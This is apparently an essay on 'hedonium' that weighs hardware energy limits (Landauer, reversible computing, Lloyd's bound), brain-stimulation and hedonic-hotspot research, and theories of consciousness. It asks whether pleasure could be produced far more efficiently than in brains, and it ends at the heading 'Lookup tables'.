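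| Operations per second for one mind | Nvidia B200 | Bostrom's 2003 hardware | 1,000 erasures per operation at 300 K | Bostrom's 2014 hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 4.4 W | 3.8 mW | 29 µW | 38 nW |
| 10¹⁵ | 440 W | 0.38 W | 2.9 mW | 3.8 µW |
| 10¹⁷ | 44 kW | 38 W | 0.29 W | 0.38 mW |
| 10¹⁸ | 440 kW | 380 W | 2.9 W | 3.8 mW |
| 10²¹ | 440 MW | 380 kW | 2.9 kW | 3.8 W |

If a 20-watt brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the hardware Bostrom described in 2014 would perform about 5 million times as many operations per joule. If the brain performs 10²¹, the hardware's advantage would shrink to a factor of 5, and hardware that erased 1,000 bits per operation would be far less efficient than the brain.

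The B200's column makes it look better than it is. A chip's rating covers only arithmetic, but simulating a brain also requires storing the strengths of its synapses and moving them to where the arithmetic happens. Carlsmith warns that memory and the speed of access to it are often the real bottleneck. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on LessWrong, makes a similar point in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He estimates that a single graphics chip of 2021 had enough arithmetic for a brain-sized network running at the brain's slow speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory. It would take about a thousand chips to hold the network. They could run a thousand copies of it at once, but moving the data would still use far more energy per copy than a brain does.

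Carlsmith asked how much computing it takes to perform the brain's tasks, but hedonium would also have to feel pleasure. A program might perform those tasks without copying whatever makes the brain feel things, so reproducing the feelings could take more detail. But pleasure might need only a small part of what the brain does.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

Better hardware couldn't give hedonium much of an advantage if brains were already about as efficient as a computer can be. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules on each, about 7 million times the Landauer limit for one bit at body temperature. Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain falls short of the thermodynamic limit by a factor of about a million. Cannell disagrees, arguing that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best possible efficiency for its size.

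Cannell has three main reasons for thinking that useful operations must use far more than kT ln 2. One is that a bit held with only about that much energy is wrong nearly half the time, because random thermal motion keeps flipping it. He thinks a reliable bit needs around 50 times more.

Wiring also uses energy. Signals in a brain or an ordinary chip lose energy along every nanometre they travel, and Cannell calculates that reliable signalling over the brain's wiring, about a million kilometres long, would use about 1 watt. Synapses need energy too. A synapse in effect multiplies signals by controlling how much charge flows, rather than working with ones and zeros, and it needs something like 100,000 charged particles to do this with 8-bit precision. For the whole brain this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, so it is not far above the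 minimum.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that physics doesn't require any of these energy losses. A reliable bit may take more energy to hold, but a well-designed machine can recover most of it when it erases the bit. Moving a bit needn't use any energy. A hard drive drifting through space uses none to carry its data any distance, and superconductors already carry current without resistance at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Multiplication doesn't have to use large numbers of charged particles either. Cannell's figures imply about 6,000 electronvolts to multiply two 8-bit numbers, whereas erasing all 16 input bits takes only 0.32 electronvolts.

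In the discussion under the post, Cannell says he meant the limits of conventional computers, which dissipate the energy of each bit, and agrees that he should have said so more consistently. He grants that exotic computers could eventually be more efficient. That settles much of the dispute. Whether exotic computers will be practical soon matters a lot for forecasting the next few decades of AI, but whoever builds hedonium could have millions of years to get them working.

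Physicists whom Carlsmith interviewed also doubt that the brain is near the Landauer limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins, come within about a factor of 100 of the limit. He expects neurons to be much less efficient, though he says he doesn't know. Riedel adds that most of what goes on in a brain, such as keeping cells alive, gives off heat but has nothing to do with computing. Biological systems sometimes use billions of molecules to convey about five bits.

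Wolpert and Cannell measure efficiency against different limits. Wolpert puts the energy use of silicon computers seven or eight orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit, the minimum that thermodynamics allows. Cannell compares graphics chips with the best that could be built from the same sort of transistors and wires, and thinks they are within one or two orders of magnitude of that limit.

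How far the brain is from any given limit depends on which of its processes count as computing. Anders Sandberg, who has written extensively about brain emulation, compares two counts in his blog post *Energetics of the brain and AI*. In the first, each synapse performs as many operations as a detailed simulation of its electrical currents would need, about 1.2 million per second. In the second, a neuron discards about one bit each time it fires, as in a simple model by Monteforte and Wolf, and the whole brain discards about 10¹¹ bits per second. Sandberg's figure for the limit at body temperature is less than half the correct value. With the correct value, the brain's energy use is about 7 times the limit on the first count, if each operation erases one bit, and about 70 billion times the limit on the second.

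The second count is more relevant if pleasure depends only on which neurons fire and when, and the first if it depends on the currents inside them. So physics alone can't settle the brain-efficiency dispute for hedonium. Thermodynamics clearly allows hardware far more efficient than a brain, but most of that potential gain would disappear if a designer had to reproduce the brain's detailed electrical activity with ordinary irreversible computing.

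### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer loses information, so a computer that never lost any could in principle go below it. This is the idea behind reversible computing, in which every step is one the machine could undo. Flipping a bit is reversible because you can recover the old value from the new one, but resetting a bit to 0 isn't, because the old value could have been either 0 or 1.

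Charles Bennett of IBM showed how to make any computation reversible. The computer keeps all its intermediate results instead of erasing them. When it has the answer, it copies the answer out and then runs all the steps in reverse, which returns the working memory to its blank state. It then has to use energy only to set up the inputs and store the outputs. Riedel says that for large computations this method is perhaps two or three times slower and needs only modestly more memory.

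Wolpert doesn't think reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit if you want to reuse the computer, since you would have to erase its intermediate results and the old input. Riedel disagrees and seems to be right, because running the computation backwards undoes the steps that produced the intermediate results, so they don't need to be erased. Wolpert's point still applies to inputs and outputs, but Riedel notes that these are usually tiny compared with the intermediate results.

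Hedonium looks like an especially good candidate for reversible computing, since it needs hardly any input and nobody has to read its output. Bostrom imagines playing one minute of ecstasy on a loop. If the program repeats the same series of states each time, every state has exactly one state before it, so in principle no step has to lose information. A program that didn't loop would occasionally have to run backwards to clear its memory. If the backward half of the run produced no experience, the pleasure per operation would fall by half, which is a small loss compared with the energy that reversible computing might save.

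Reversible computing couldn't bring the energy down to zero. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that a computer would still have to erase bits to create blank memory and correct errors. But errors may be rare. If only one operation in a billion erased a bit, the average minimum energy per operation under Landauer's limit would be a billionth of what it is when every operation erases one.

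The machine would also have to avoid other losses, such as friction and electrical resistance, which is the hard part. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, describes the obstacles in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020). The closest working examples at the time were fairly simple systems such as oscillators. The biggest problem was reducing the energy a device loses when it runs fast, and he didn't know whether physics sets a limit on this. He expected the change to reversible computing might take decades even after researchers had solved the fundamental problems. Research on it had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing.

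Reversible logic helps little until these other losses are small because, as Riedel says, a chip that already wastes thousands of times kT on each operation gains almost nothing by avoiding the last kT ln 2. Frank sees no sign that brains use reversible logic. A reversible circuit might send signals by inertia, with little loss, while neurons rely on diffusion and on pushing ions across membranes. So if reversible computing works, it could give designed matter an advantage that brains don't seem to have evolved.

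### Waiting for a colder universe

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls as the temperature falls, and the universe is getting colder. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilisations may therefore be aestivating (lying dormant through a hot season), which could explain why we don't see any aliens. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 K. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to around 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Computers won't have anything colder to shed their heat into, because an expanding universe like ours produces faint radiation at that temperature. A joule would then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as at 3 K.

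A civilisation might not want to wait that long, because cooling below about 10⁻⁸ K no longer reduces memory errors, which at that point come mainly from quantum tunnelling instead of heat. The universe will reach that temperature in 270 billion years, when a joule would be enough for about 300 million times as many erasures as now.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, think this argument wrongly assumes that a computer has to dump its entropy into the background radiation, when it could put it into other matter. A civilisation with a hot rock and a cold rock could run an engine on the heat flowing between them, use the engine to erase bits, and leave the entropy in the cold rock. This works until the rocks reach the same temperature. The process uses up negentropy, which is the difference between the entropy the civilisation's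 matter has and the most it could have. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory whenever it is used, so there's no reason to wait.

Waiting starts to pay only once a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it all to one temperature. Bennett and colleagues work out what would happen then. If the matter is at temperature R, the sky is at temperature T and C is the matter's heat capacity, the number of bits it can erase is

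**C/(k ln 2) × (R/T − 1 − ln(R/T))**

For matter at 300 K and a sky at 3 K, the expression in brackets is about 94. If the civilisation waits until the sky is at 0.03 K, it is about 9,990, so waiting yields about 106 times as many erasures. A civilisation that didn't wait, and used up each small temperature difference as the sky cooled, would get almost nothing beyond the original 94. It might get round this by trapping some of today's background radiation in an insulated box and using it as a second rock.

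Bennett and colleagues seem right that nobody needs to put off computing while there are still stars and cold planets to use. Their reply also shows that the amount of computation a joule allows depends on where the entropy can go. They don't rule out a huge bonus at the very end, though they doubt it would hold in a more realistic model of the universe. Any such bonus would apply to all computing, so it could increase hedonium's advantage over warm biological brains but not over other digital minds.

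### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

*Ultimate physical limits to computation*, by the physicist Seth Lloyd, calculates the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given energy can change from one state to a clearly different one. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd takes E to be all the energy in a kilogram of mass, 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and gets 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. If each mind needs 10¹⁸ operations per second, that would be enough for about 5 × 10³² minds, thousands of times more than Bostrom gets from an entire star.

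Lloyd's bound and the Landauer limit aren't comparable, because Lloyd's formula uses the energy a computer contains while it runs, whereas the Landauer limit concerns the energy it gives off as heat. A joule inside Lloyd's computer could take part in 6 × 10³³ operations every second without being used up. His bound therefore doesn't tell us how many operations a computer can perform per joule consumed, which we would need to compare it with a 20-watt brain.

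The computer is also far from a practical design. All of its mass would have to be available as energy for computing, and that energy, about as much as a 21-megaton bomb releases, would have to be contained in one litre. Its builders would need complete control over its physical state. In an ordinary laptop, nearly all the energy is locked up in the mass of its particles, and each bit uses billions of electrons to make the machine reliable and possible to manufacture.

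Lloyd says there's no guarantee that anyone will reach these limits. Moore's law would have to continue for about 250 years for computers to reach them, which he calls "highly unlikely" in a passage that Magnus Vinding quotes in *The future of growth*. Some quantum devices already flip single bits as fast as the formula allows, so the bound is realistic for a single gate, but that doesn't show that a kilogram of matter could do the same. The bound can still rule out some claims, such as that a kilogram of hedonium would perform 10⁶⁰ operations per second.

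## What electrodes and lesions show about pleasure in the brain

Better hardware would give hedonium more operations per joule, but how much pleasure each operation yields depends partly on how much of a brain a designer could leave out. If a few small clumps of cells produce all the pleasure while the rest of the brain handles tasks such as moving the legs and recognising faces, a program could keep those clumps and omit everything else. The evidence on this comes from electrodes, drugs and brain damage, and the most famous experiments, in which rats pressed a lever for current, are the least helpful.

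### Rats at the lever

James Olds discovered that brain stimulation could be reinforcing while giving a rat short bursts of current as it wandered around an open space. He noticed that the rat kept going back to where it had received the last burst, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the effect in the septal area, towards the front of the brain, and in several other regions.

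*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the follow-up experiments. Each rat was put in a small box with a pedal that sent current to its brain. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, so the rat had to let go and press again to get more. When the pedal did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, while looking out of the box's only opening, and five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, the rate depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes at the front of the forebrain pressed about 200 times an hour. Those with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger and sex, often pressed around 5,000 times an hour. The highest rate, from an electrode in the midbrain, was 7,000 an hour, or nearly two presses a second.

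Olds also tested how much pain rats would accept to get the brain current. After three presses at one lever, a rat had to cross an electrified grid to reach another lever for three more, and the shock to its feet got stronger with each crossing. Well-fed rats accepted much stronger shocks to get the current than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours accepted to get food. Hungry rats often ignored food in favour of the current.

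Rats would work to stimulate a large area of the brain. Olds's group placed 76 electrodes around the midbrain and forebrain. Rats pressed a pedal repeatedly to stimulate 36 of the sites, avoided the pedal at 11 and did neither at the other 29. If all 36 sites produced pleasure, pleasure would depend on a large share of the brain, and a designer of hedonium couldn't leave much of the brain out.

In his own review, Olds describes a rat that pressed a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. In an account by Olds on HedWeb's *James Olds*, another rat pressed about seven more times after he switched off the current, then went to sleep. In popular accounts, the rats press until they die. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, say that Olds and Milner's rats eventually died of exhaustion,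 but add that in many cases the experimenters stopped first.

### What people said they felt

People, unlike rats, can describe what the current feels like. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes in psychiatric patients' brains in the 1950s. One patient, B-19, could turn on the current by pressing a button. He pressed it up to thousands of times and protested when the staff took it away. Heath reported that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. But it never produced an orgasm, and it left him wanting to press the button again.

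*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* studied two patients and found that people will press for stimulation at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. That alone should make us careful about inferring bliss from a rat's 5,000 presses an hour.

Heath's work was also unethical. Many of his patients lived in institutions. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* quotes a later assessment that his group had little experience of implanting electrodes and that early patients had high rates of complications, such as infections and seizures. The patients felt pleasure, but the treatment didn't do much for their schizophrenia. In an experiment published in 1963, his group put electrodes in eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain, gave him a lever and a button, and kept changing which electrodes these controlled. *When “altering brain function” becomes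 “mind control”* uses this experiment as its clear example of mind control. Heath also used the stimulation to try to make B-19, who was gay, attracted to women. His patients depended on a psychiatrist with firm ideas about what they should feel, so their reports of pleasure deserve some caution.

The best-documented later case is a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reports that the current also gave her erotic sensations, though again no orgasm. She came to use the stimulator all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded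 the device back.

Her erotic sensations often came with an undercurrent of anxiety, and she became extremely thirsty. In the two years before the report, she had frequent anxiety attacks and felt detached from herself. These effects don't suggest that she had found the greatest pleasure available to a human brain. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) mentions a similar case from 2005.

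### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, thinks the current in such cases mostly produces wanting, the pull that makes an animal go after something, rather than liking, the pleasure of getting it. Different brain systems produce the two.

To test this, researchers need a measure of liking that doesn't depend on how hard an animal works, so they use facial reactions. A newborn baby relaxes its face and licks its lips when given something sweet, and grimaces at something bitter. Rats react in much the same way, sticking out their tongues rhythmically for sugar, and gaping and shaking their heads at bitter tastes. An experimenter can drip sugar water into a rat's mouth through a tube and count the reactions, without the rat having to want the sugar water or do anything to get it.

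Berridge and Kringelbach's *Pleasure systems in the brain* (2015) reviews studies in which researchers changed wanting and liking separately. Rats with only about 1% of their usual dopamine, a brain chemical that people used to think produced pleasure, still had completely normal liking reactions to sugar, like the rats Shriver cites. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate sweet tastes as highly as anyone else does. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people want cocaine, but not how much they say they enjoy it.

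Berridge and Elliot Valenstein ran the opposite experiment in 1991. They used electrodes to stimulate the hypothalamus, where Olds's rats had eagerly pressed a lever for stimulation, and the rats ate at least four times as much as usual. But the rats didn't lick their lips more, as they should have if the current made food taste better. If anything, they gaped more, as though the sugar had turned slightly bitter.

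Dopamine drugs seem to have a similar effect on people. Some Parkinson's patients on high doses develop compulsions to gamble, shop or watch pornography, usually without reporting intense pleasure.

This argument has two weak points. The facial reactions show how much a rat likes sugar while the current is on, but the current might feel good in itself without making the sugar taste better. Berridge and Kringelbach accept this, which is why they went back to the human cases. But those cases are ambiguous. Berridge's group point out that nobody quoted B-19 as saying that the current felt nice, yet Heath did list pleasure among B-19's feelings. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that intense wanting can make everything look so attractive that people mistake it for pleasure. That may be true, but it seems hard to test, and a hedonist might wonder whether somebody can sincerely feel that they are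 enjoying themselves and be wrong.

Some electrodes may have produced pleasure, but frantic pressing is poor evidence of it. This undermines the popular picture of the wirehead as someone in such bliss that they forget to eat. The woman with the dial looks more like someone who can't stop scratching. Turchin and Denkenberger's worry that wireheading could contribute to the decline of civilisation still stands, because a compulsion can ruin people's lives whether or not they enjoy it. But the rats are poor evidence of how intense artificial pleasure could be, because the electrodes probably stimulated the brain's system for wanting rather than its system for pleasure. Matter designed to want things as much as possible might therefore contain no pleasure at all.

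It's also unclear whether stimulation would keep feeling good. Olds's rats usually pressed at the same rate for months, and one did so every day for eight months. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down when they had unlimited access. One that pressed 1,000 times when it had an hour of access a day pressed only about 1,000 times in a whole day when the current was always available. But pressing rates measure wanting. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that with repeated drug use, wanting can grow while the brain's pleasure mechanisms become less responsive, so a rat could keep pressing at the same rate while feeling less pleasure.

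The long-term human data are about pain. *Centromedian–Parafascicular and Somatosensory Thalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes 33 people who received permanent stimulators for chronic pain, some in the same part of the thalamus where the woman with the dial had hers. Among 18 whom doctors followed for more than four years, eight still had at least a 50% reduction in their worst pain. Stimulation can therefore keep relieving pain for years in some patients, but that is little evidence about whether anyone would still enjoy a pleasure electrode after ten years. Tolerance is mainly a problem for people who want an electrode in their own brain, because a designer of hedonium could try to leave it out.

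### Hedonic hotspots

If most of the area Olds mapped produces wanting, the part that produces liking could be much smaller. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge describes the liking circuit as small and fragile and the wanting circuit as large and robust. He thinks this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

The liking circuit includes several "hedonic hotspots", small patches where the right drug makes rats enjoy a sweet taste more, judging by their facial reactions. To find one, researchers put a thin tube into a rat's brain, inject a tiny drop of a drug and then drip sugar water into the rat's mouth. They film its face from below, count the reactions frame by frame and compare them with the same rat's reactions after an injection without the drug. Afterwards they slice the brain to see where the tube ended. They repeat this at many sites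 to map the hotspots.

The best-studied hotspot is in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system deep in the forebrain. Opioids injected there at least double the number of liking reactions to sugar. The hotspot takes up about a tenth of the nucleus accumbens, and an injection further back halves the reactions. Another hotspot is at the back of the ventral pallidum, which receives many of the signals that leave the nucleus accumbens. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* gives this second hotspot's volume as roughly 0.8 cubic millimetres. The brainstem also has one, and the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has two: one in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, and one in the insula, a fold at the side.

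Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, added a sixth hotspot, in an area that receives signals about smells. Three drugs tested there in 13 rats raised liking reactions to between 173% and 198% of normal. In 12 other rats, none of the drugs increased liking when injected into the outer side of the same structure, and an opioid cut it to 61% of normal. Another 2026 paper, by Ileana Morales and Berridge, reports that they increased liking in the orbitofrontal cortex and insula by using light to control neurons. Using light helps because it acts only on neurons that researchers have made sensitive to it, whereas a drug can spread beyond the injection site.

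Each hotspot in a rat's brain is about 1 cubic millimetre. Berridge and Kringelbach estimate that a human hotspot might be about a cubic centimetre, if hotspots scale with brain size. Nobody has mapped one in a person this way, because it would involve injecting drugs deep into a healthy brain for no medical reason.

The circuit might produce other pleasures besides that of sugar, in which case a designer could build one circuit instead of one for each kind of pleasure. Brain scans show a lot of overlap between the areas active during food, sex, music, drugs and seeing loved ones. But scans miss fine detail, and an area active during pleasure may only be involved in remembering it or deciding what to do next.

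### Animals and children without a cortex

Brain damage can show which regions pleasure doesn't need. In the 1950s surgeons removed or disconnected most of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in thousands of lobotomy patients. As far as anyone could tell, the patients kept most of their pleasures, though their judgement suffered. Berridge and Kringelbach also describe a patient who had lost the orbitofrontal cortex, the front of the insula and several other areas linked to pleasure in brain scans. The patient still spoke of "a strong feeling of happiness" at playing games with the researchers.

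Some children are born with almost no cortex. One six-year-old boy had no brain tissue in front of his thalamus apart from small remnants of the temporal lobes. He smiled when people spoke to him and giggled when they played with him, and he reacted more strongly to people than to his favourite toys or music. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker reported that when a familiar adult plays with such children, their response can build from smiles to giggles to great excitement.

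Four of the six hotspots discovered so far are in or near the front of the forebrain, and a fifth is in the insula, which is part of the cortex. A brain like the boy's lacks these structures, leaving only the hotspot in the brainstem. So if he felt pleasure, most of the hotspots aren't necessary for it, at least in a brain that developed without them.

A rat still shows liking reactions to sugar after a surgeon cuts through its midbrain, disconnecting the entire forebrain. But if the surgeon removes only the front of the forebrain and leaves the hypothalamus and thalamus, sugar produces disgust. Damage to the ventral pallidum hotspot alone has the same effect. Berridge and Kringelbach propose that the ventral pallidum normally suppresses disgust circuits further down in the brain, so removing it releases them. Removing those circuits as well restores the liking reactions.

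This should worry anyone who plans to delete parts of a mind until only pleasure is left. A bad cut could leave a program that hates everything rather than one that feels nothing. The same may be true of people, because *Can they Feel?* notes reports of patients with ventral pallidum damage who lost some or all of their ability to feel pleasure.

The main objection is that a smile or a lick of the lips may not involve any feeling. Berridge and Kringelbach put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the reaction, because it can happen without conscious pleasure even in healthy adults. In one experiment, researchers showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces changed how much people drank afterwards and how highly they rated the drink, but not how they said they felt. Kringelbach and Berridge (2009) suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex and related areas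 turn the basic reaction into a conscious feeling. If so, the boy without a cortex may have giggled without enjoying anything.

The patient who lost the orbitofrontal cortex and still reported happiness is evidence against giving that area such an important role. But most of the patient's other cortex was intact, so the case doesn't show that someone could feel happy without any cortex. A child who laughs more and more as a game goes on seems to be showing more than a reflex, and it would be reckless to treat such a child as unable to feel. But how confident we should be that the child feels something depends on which theory of consciousness is right, and we can't settle that by watching more children play.

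### Why a trigger isn't enough

Even if opioids in a cubic millimetre of tissue can double a rat's enjoyment, that tissue might feel nothing by itself. It could be like a radio's volume knob, which can double the loudness but makes no sound without the rest of the radio.

The experiments suggest that hotspots amplify liking reactions that other parts of the brain have to start. Murata and Berridge saw no liking reactions after the injection until they put sugar in the rat's mouth. The hotspots also seem to depend on each other. Blocking opioids in the ventral pallidum hotspot completely prevents a drug in the nucleus accumbens hotspot from increasing liking, and the reverse is also true. Destroying the nucleus accumbens hotspot doesn't reduce ordinary liking, which suggests that the pleasure isn't located there.

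Murata and Berridge also looked for signs of activity elsewhere after injecting an opioid into the new hotspot. Activity seemed to rise in two of the other hotspots, but neither increase remained significant after they corrected for checking 22 regions. An increase in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons begin, did remain significant. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes scans of the woman with the dial. One electrode on one side of her thalamus raised energy use in both halves of her brain, so whatever she felt involved much more than the tissue at the electrode's tip.

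The effect of a patch of brain tissue can also depend on the animal's surroundings. A drug that blocks certain signals in the nucleus accumbens makes rats eat greedily when injected near the front and act terrified when injected near the back. At many sites in between, it makes rats eat in a quiet room that smells of home, but behave fearfully in a room with bright lights and loud rock music. These are effects on motivation, so they don't directly show that pleasure can flip to displeasure. But they make it hard to believe that a designer could copy a cubic centimetre of nucleus accumbens, run it alone and be sure of producing anything pleasant.

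### How much of a brain could go

These findings allow a rough estimate of how much computation a designer could save. At one extreme, pleasure needs the whole brain and the designer could leave nothing out.

At the other extreme, pleasure needs only the hotspots. Suppose all six exist in people, each takes up a cubic centimetre, and each side of the brain has one of each. They would fill 12 of the brain's roughly 1,400 cubic centimetres, or about 0.9%. If computation is spread evenly through the brain, running only the hotspots would take about 120 times less computation than running the whole brain.

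Volume is a crude measure of computation, so neuron counts are useful too. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons per brain in a study of four men's brains. Of these, 69 billion were in the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the head that helps coordinate movement, 16 billion were in the cerebral cortex, and fewer than a billion were in the rest of the brain. The cerebellum made up only a tenth of the brain's weight.

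| What the designer keeps | Share of weight or volume | Saving | Share of neurons | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 100% | None | 100% | None |
| All but the cerebellum | 90% | 1.1 times | 20% | 5 times |
| All but the cerebellum and cerebral cortex | 8% | 13 times | 0.8% | 120 times |
| Six hotspots | 0.9% | 120 times | Unknown | Unknown |

The two figures of 120 match only by coincidence.

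Leaving out the cerebellum looks fairly safe. A few people have been born without one, and although they have trouble with movement and speech, they are plainly conscious. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons, but removing it would probably reduce the computing needed by much less than 80%. Most of its neurons are tiny granule cells with about four inputs each, while a typical neuron in the cortex has thousands. This estimate assumes that each signal crossing a synapse takes about the same amount of computing.

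Dropping the cortex as well is far more speculative, since it assumes that the children born without one really feel pleasure. There is hardly any evidence for the bottom row, because nobody has seen hotspots produce even a liking reaction without the surrounding circuits.

A designer could save more than the factor of 120 if pleasure needs only one of the hotspots, or only some of the neurons in each. But a millionfold saving would take more than leaving out parts of the brain, such as a much simpler way of doing what the remaining neurons do.

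Even a 120-fold saving is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computing a brain does, since Carlsmith's main range spans a factor of 10,000. So if hedonium were to outdo brains a millionfold, most of the advantage would have to come from the hardware, from pleasures much more intense than ours, or from a program that feels pleasure without working much like a brain.

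## Whether a stripped-down program would feel anything

We think other beings are conscious mostly because they resemble us. Other people have brains like ours, behave as we do and tell us how they feel. A whole brain emulation would keep the behaviour and the reports, and would copy the brain's activity in detail. Hedonium would have no tasks to perform and no language for reporting feelings, and each part removed to save computing resources would make it less like anything we know to be conscious.

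A hedonist might keep stripping down the program anyway. Suppose a full emulation has a 50% chance of feeling pleasure, and a program that needs a thousandth of the computation has a 5% chance. Suppose also that both would feel the same amount of pleasure if they felt any. The small program then has a hundred times the expected pleasure per operation. Further cuts are worthwhile as long as they shrink the computation by a larger factor than the probability. A hedonist who reasons this way could end up filling galaxies with something that almost certainly feels nothing. The reasoning also requires actual estimates of the probabilities, which depend on theories of consciousness that disagree widely.

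### Nine neurons

Many theories of consciousness, taken literally, apply to absurdly small systems. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) give several examples in *Consciousness & the small network argument*. If signals looping back to their source were enough, two neurons connected to each other would be conscious. If synchronised firing were enough, three neurons would do. If it were enough for neurons to compete until the winner settled into a stable pattern with its inputs, seven would do. If a loop between perception and action were enough, a thermostat would be conscious, because it has a sensor and a switch.

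Adding requirements to a theory of consciousness does little to rule out tiny networks. A network can have attention if it gets one extra input from a second small group of cells. A pocket calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2, presumably without feeling anything. Ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, seem no more likely to be conscious than three. In 1998 Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure of complexity that identifies a tightly connected cluster with a wide range of internal states. Herzog and colleagues describe nine neurons, in three weakly linked groups, that meet this standard.

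Herzog and colleagues conclude from this that the theories have left something out. They think attention, feedback and complexity matter, but that none of them is sufficient for consciousness. Someone who wants to build hedonium could instead treat the result as good news, because a conscious network of nine neurons would be nearly ten billion times smaller than a human brain.

Their conclusion fits the evidence better. Researchers usually identify these conditions by comparing a person's brain when they notice something with the same brain when they don't. This comparison can show what makes the difference in a brain that already has everything else, but it is little guide to what the same activity would do on its own.

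Some theorists accept that tiny networks have minds. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme has suggested that each small network has a minute amount of consciousness. Herzog and colleagues ask what would happen if somebody connected two conscious networks of three neurons each. The result might be one mind, two, or several new ones, and it's unclear why a brain would have a unified experience. *Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness* goes further and proposes that a person's apparently single mind is really many minds, each belonging to a different neuron. This doesn't obviously favour hedonium over brains, since a brain would also be full of minds.

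### What could go without ending the pleasure

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work without awareness, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. Pleasure would then depend on systems that receive the broadcast. These include memory, planning and language, so a designer who removed them all, as Bostrom's AI might, could end the pleasure. Nobody knows how many receiving systems are enough. In *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) use what they call a minimal network to model why people miss things in plain view. They offer it to clarify how brains work, and a model can reproduce that pattern without experiencing anything.

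On higher-order theories, such as David Rosenthal's, a mental state is conscious only if the mind also represents itself as being in that state. A reward circuit that nothing monitored would therefore produce no felt pleasure, so a designer would have to keep the monitoring even if vision and speech could be removed. But the designer might be able to remove the reward circuit. Some defenders of these theories think that a mind that wrongly represented itself as being in a pleasant state would have the same experience as one that really was. If so, the simplest hedonium might be a monitor that always represented pleasure, with no reward circuit to monitor. Herzog and colleagues think their argument applies to higher-order theories too, and such a monitor illustrates why.

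Both theories concern functions well above the level of ions and membranes, so under either one, a program that simulates neurons more coarsely should still be able to feel, as long as the broadcast or the monitoring still works.

Integrated information theory, which Tononi developed from his earlier work, makes it much less likely that software could feel anything. It holds that consciousness depends on Φ (phi), a measure of how much a system's physical parts influence one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Its proponents think an ordinary digital chip has hardly any Φ, whatever program it runs, because of how its circuits are connected. If they are right, even a perfect emulation of a happy person on such a chip would feel next to nothing, and Bostrom's savings would make no difference there.

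Different hardware might have plenty of Φ. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a simple grid of logic gates could have more Φ than a human brain, although it does nothing intelligent. He meant this as a refutation of Tononi's theory, but Tononi accepted the result. If Tononi is right, consciousness might be easy to produce with the right hardware, but making it pleasant is a separate problem. Michael Johnson, a co-founder of the Qualia Research Institute, has conjectured that pleasure corresponds to symmetry in the mathematical structure of an experience, but nobody has confirmed this.

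### Lookup tables

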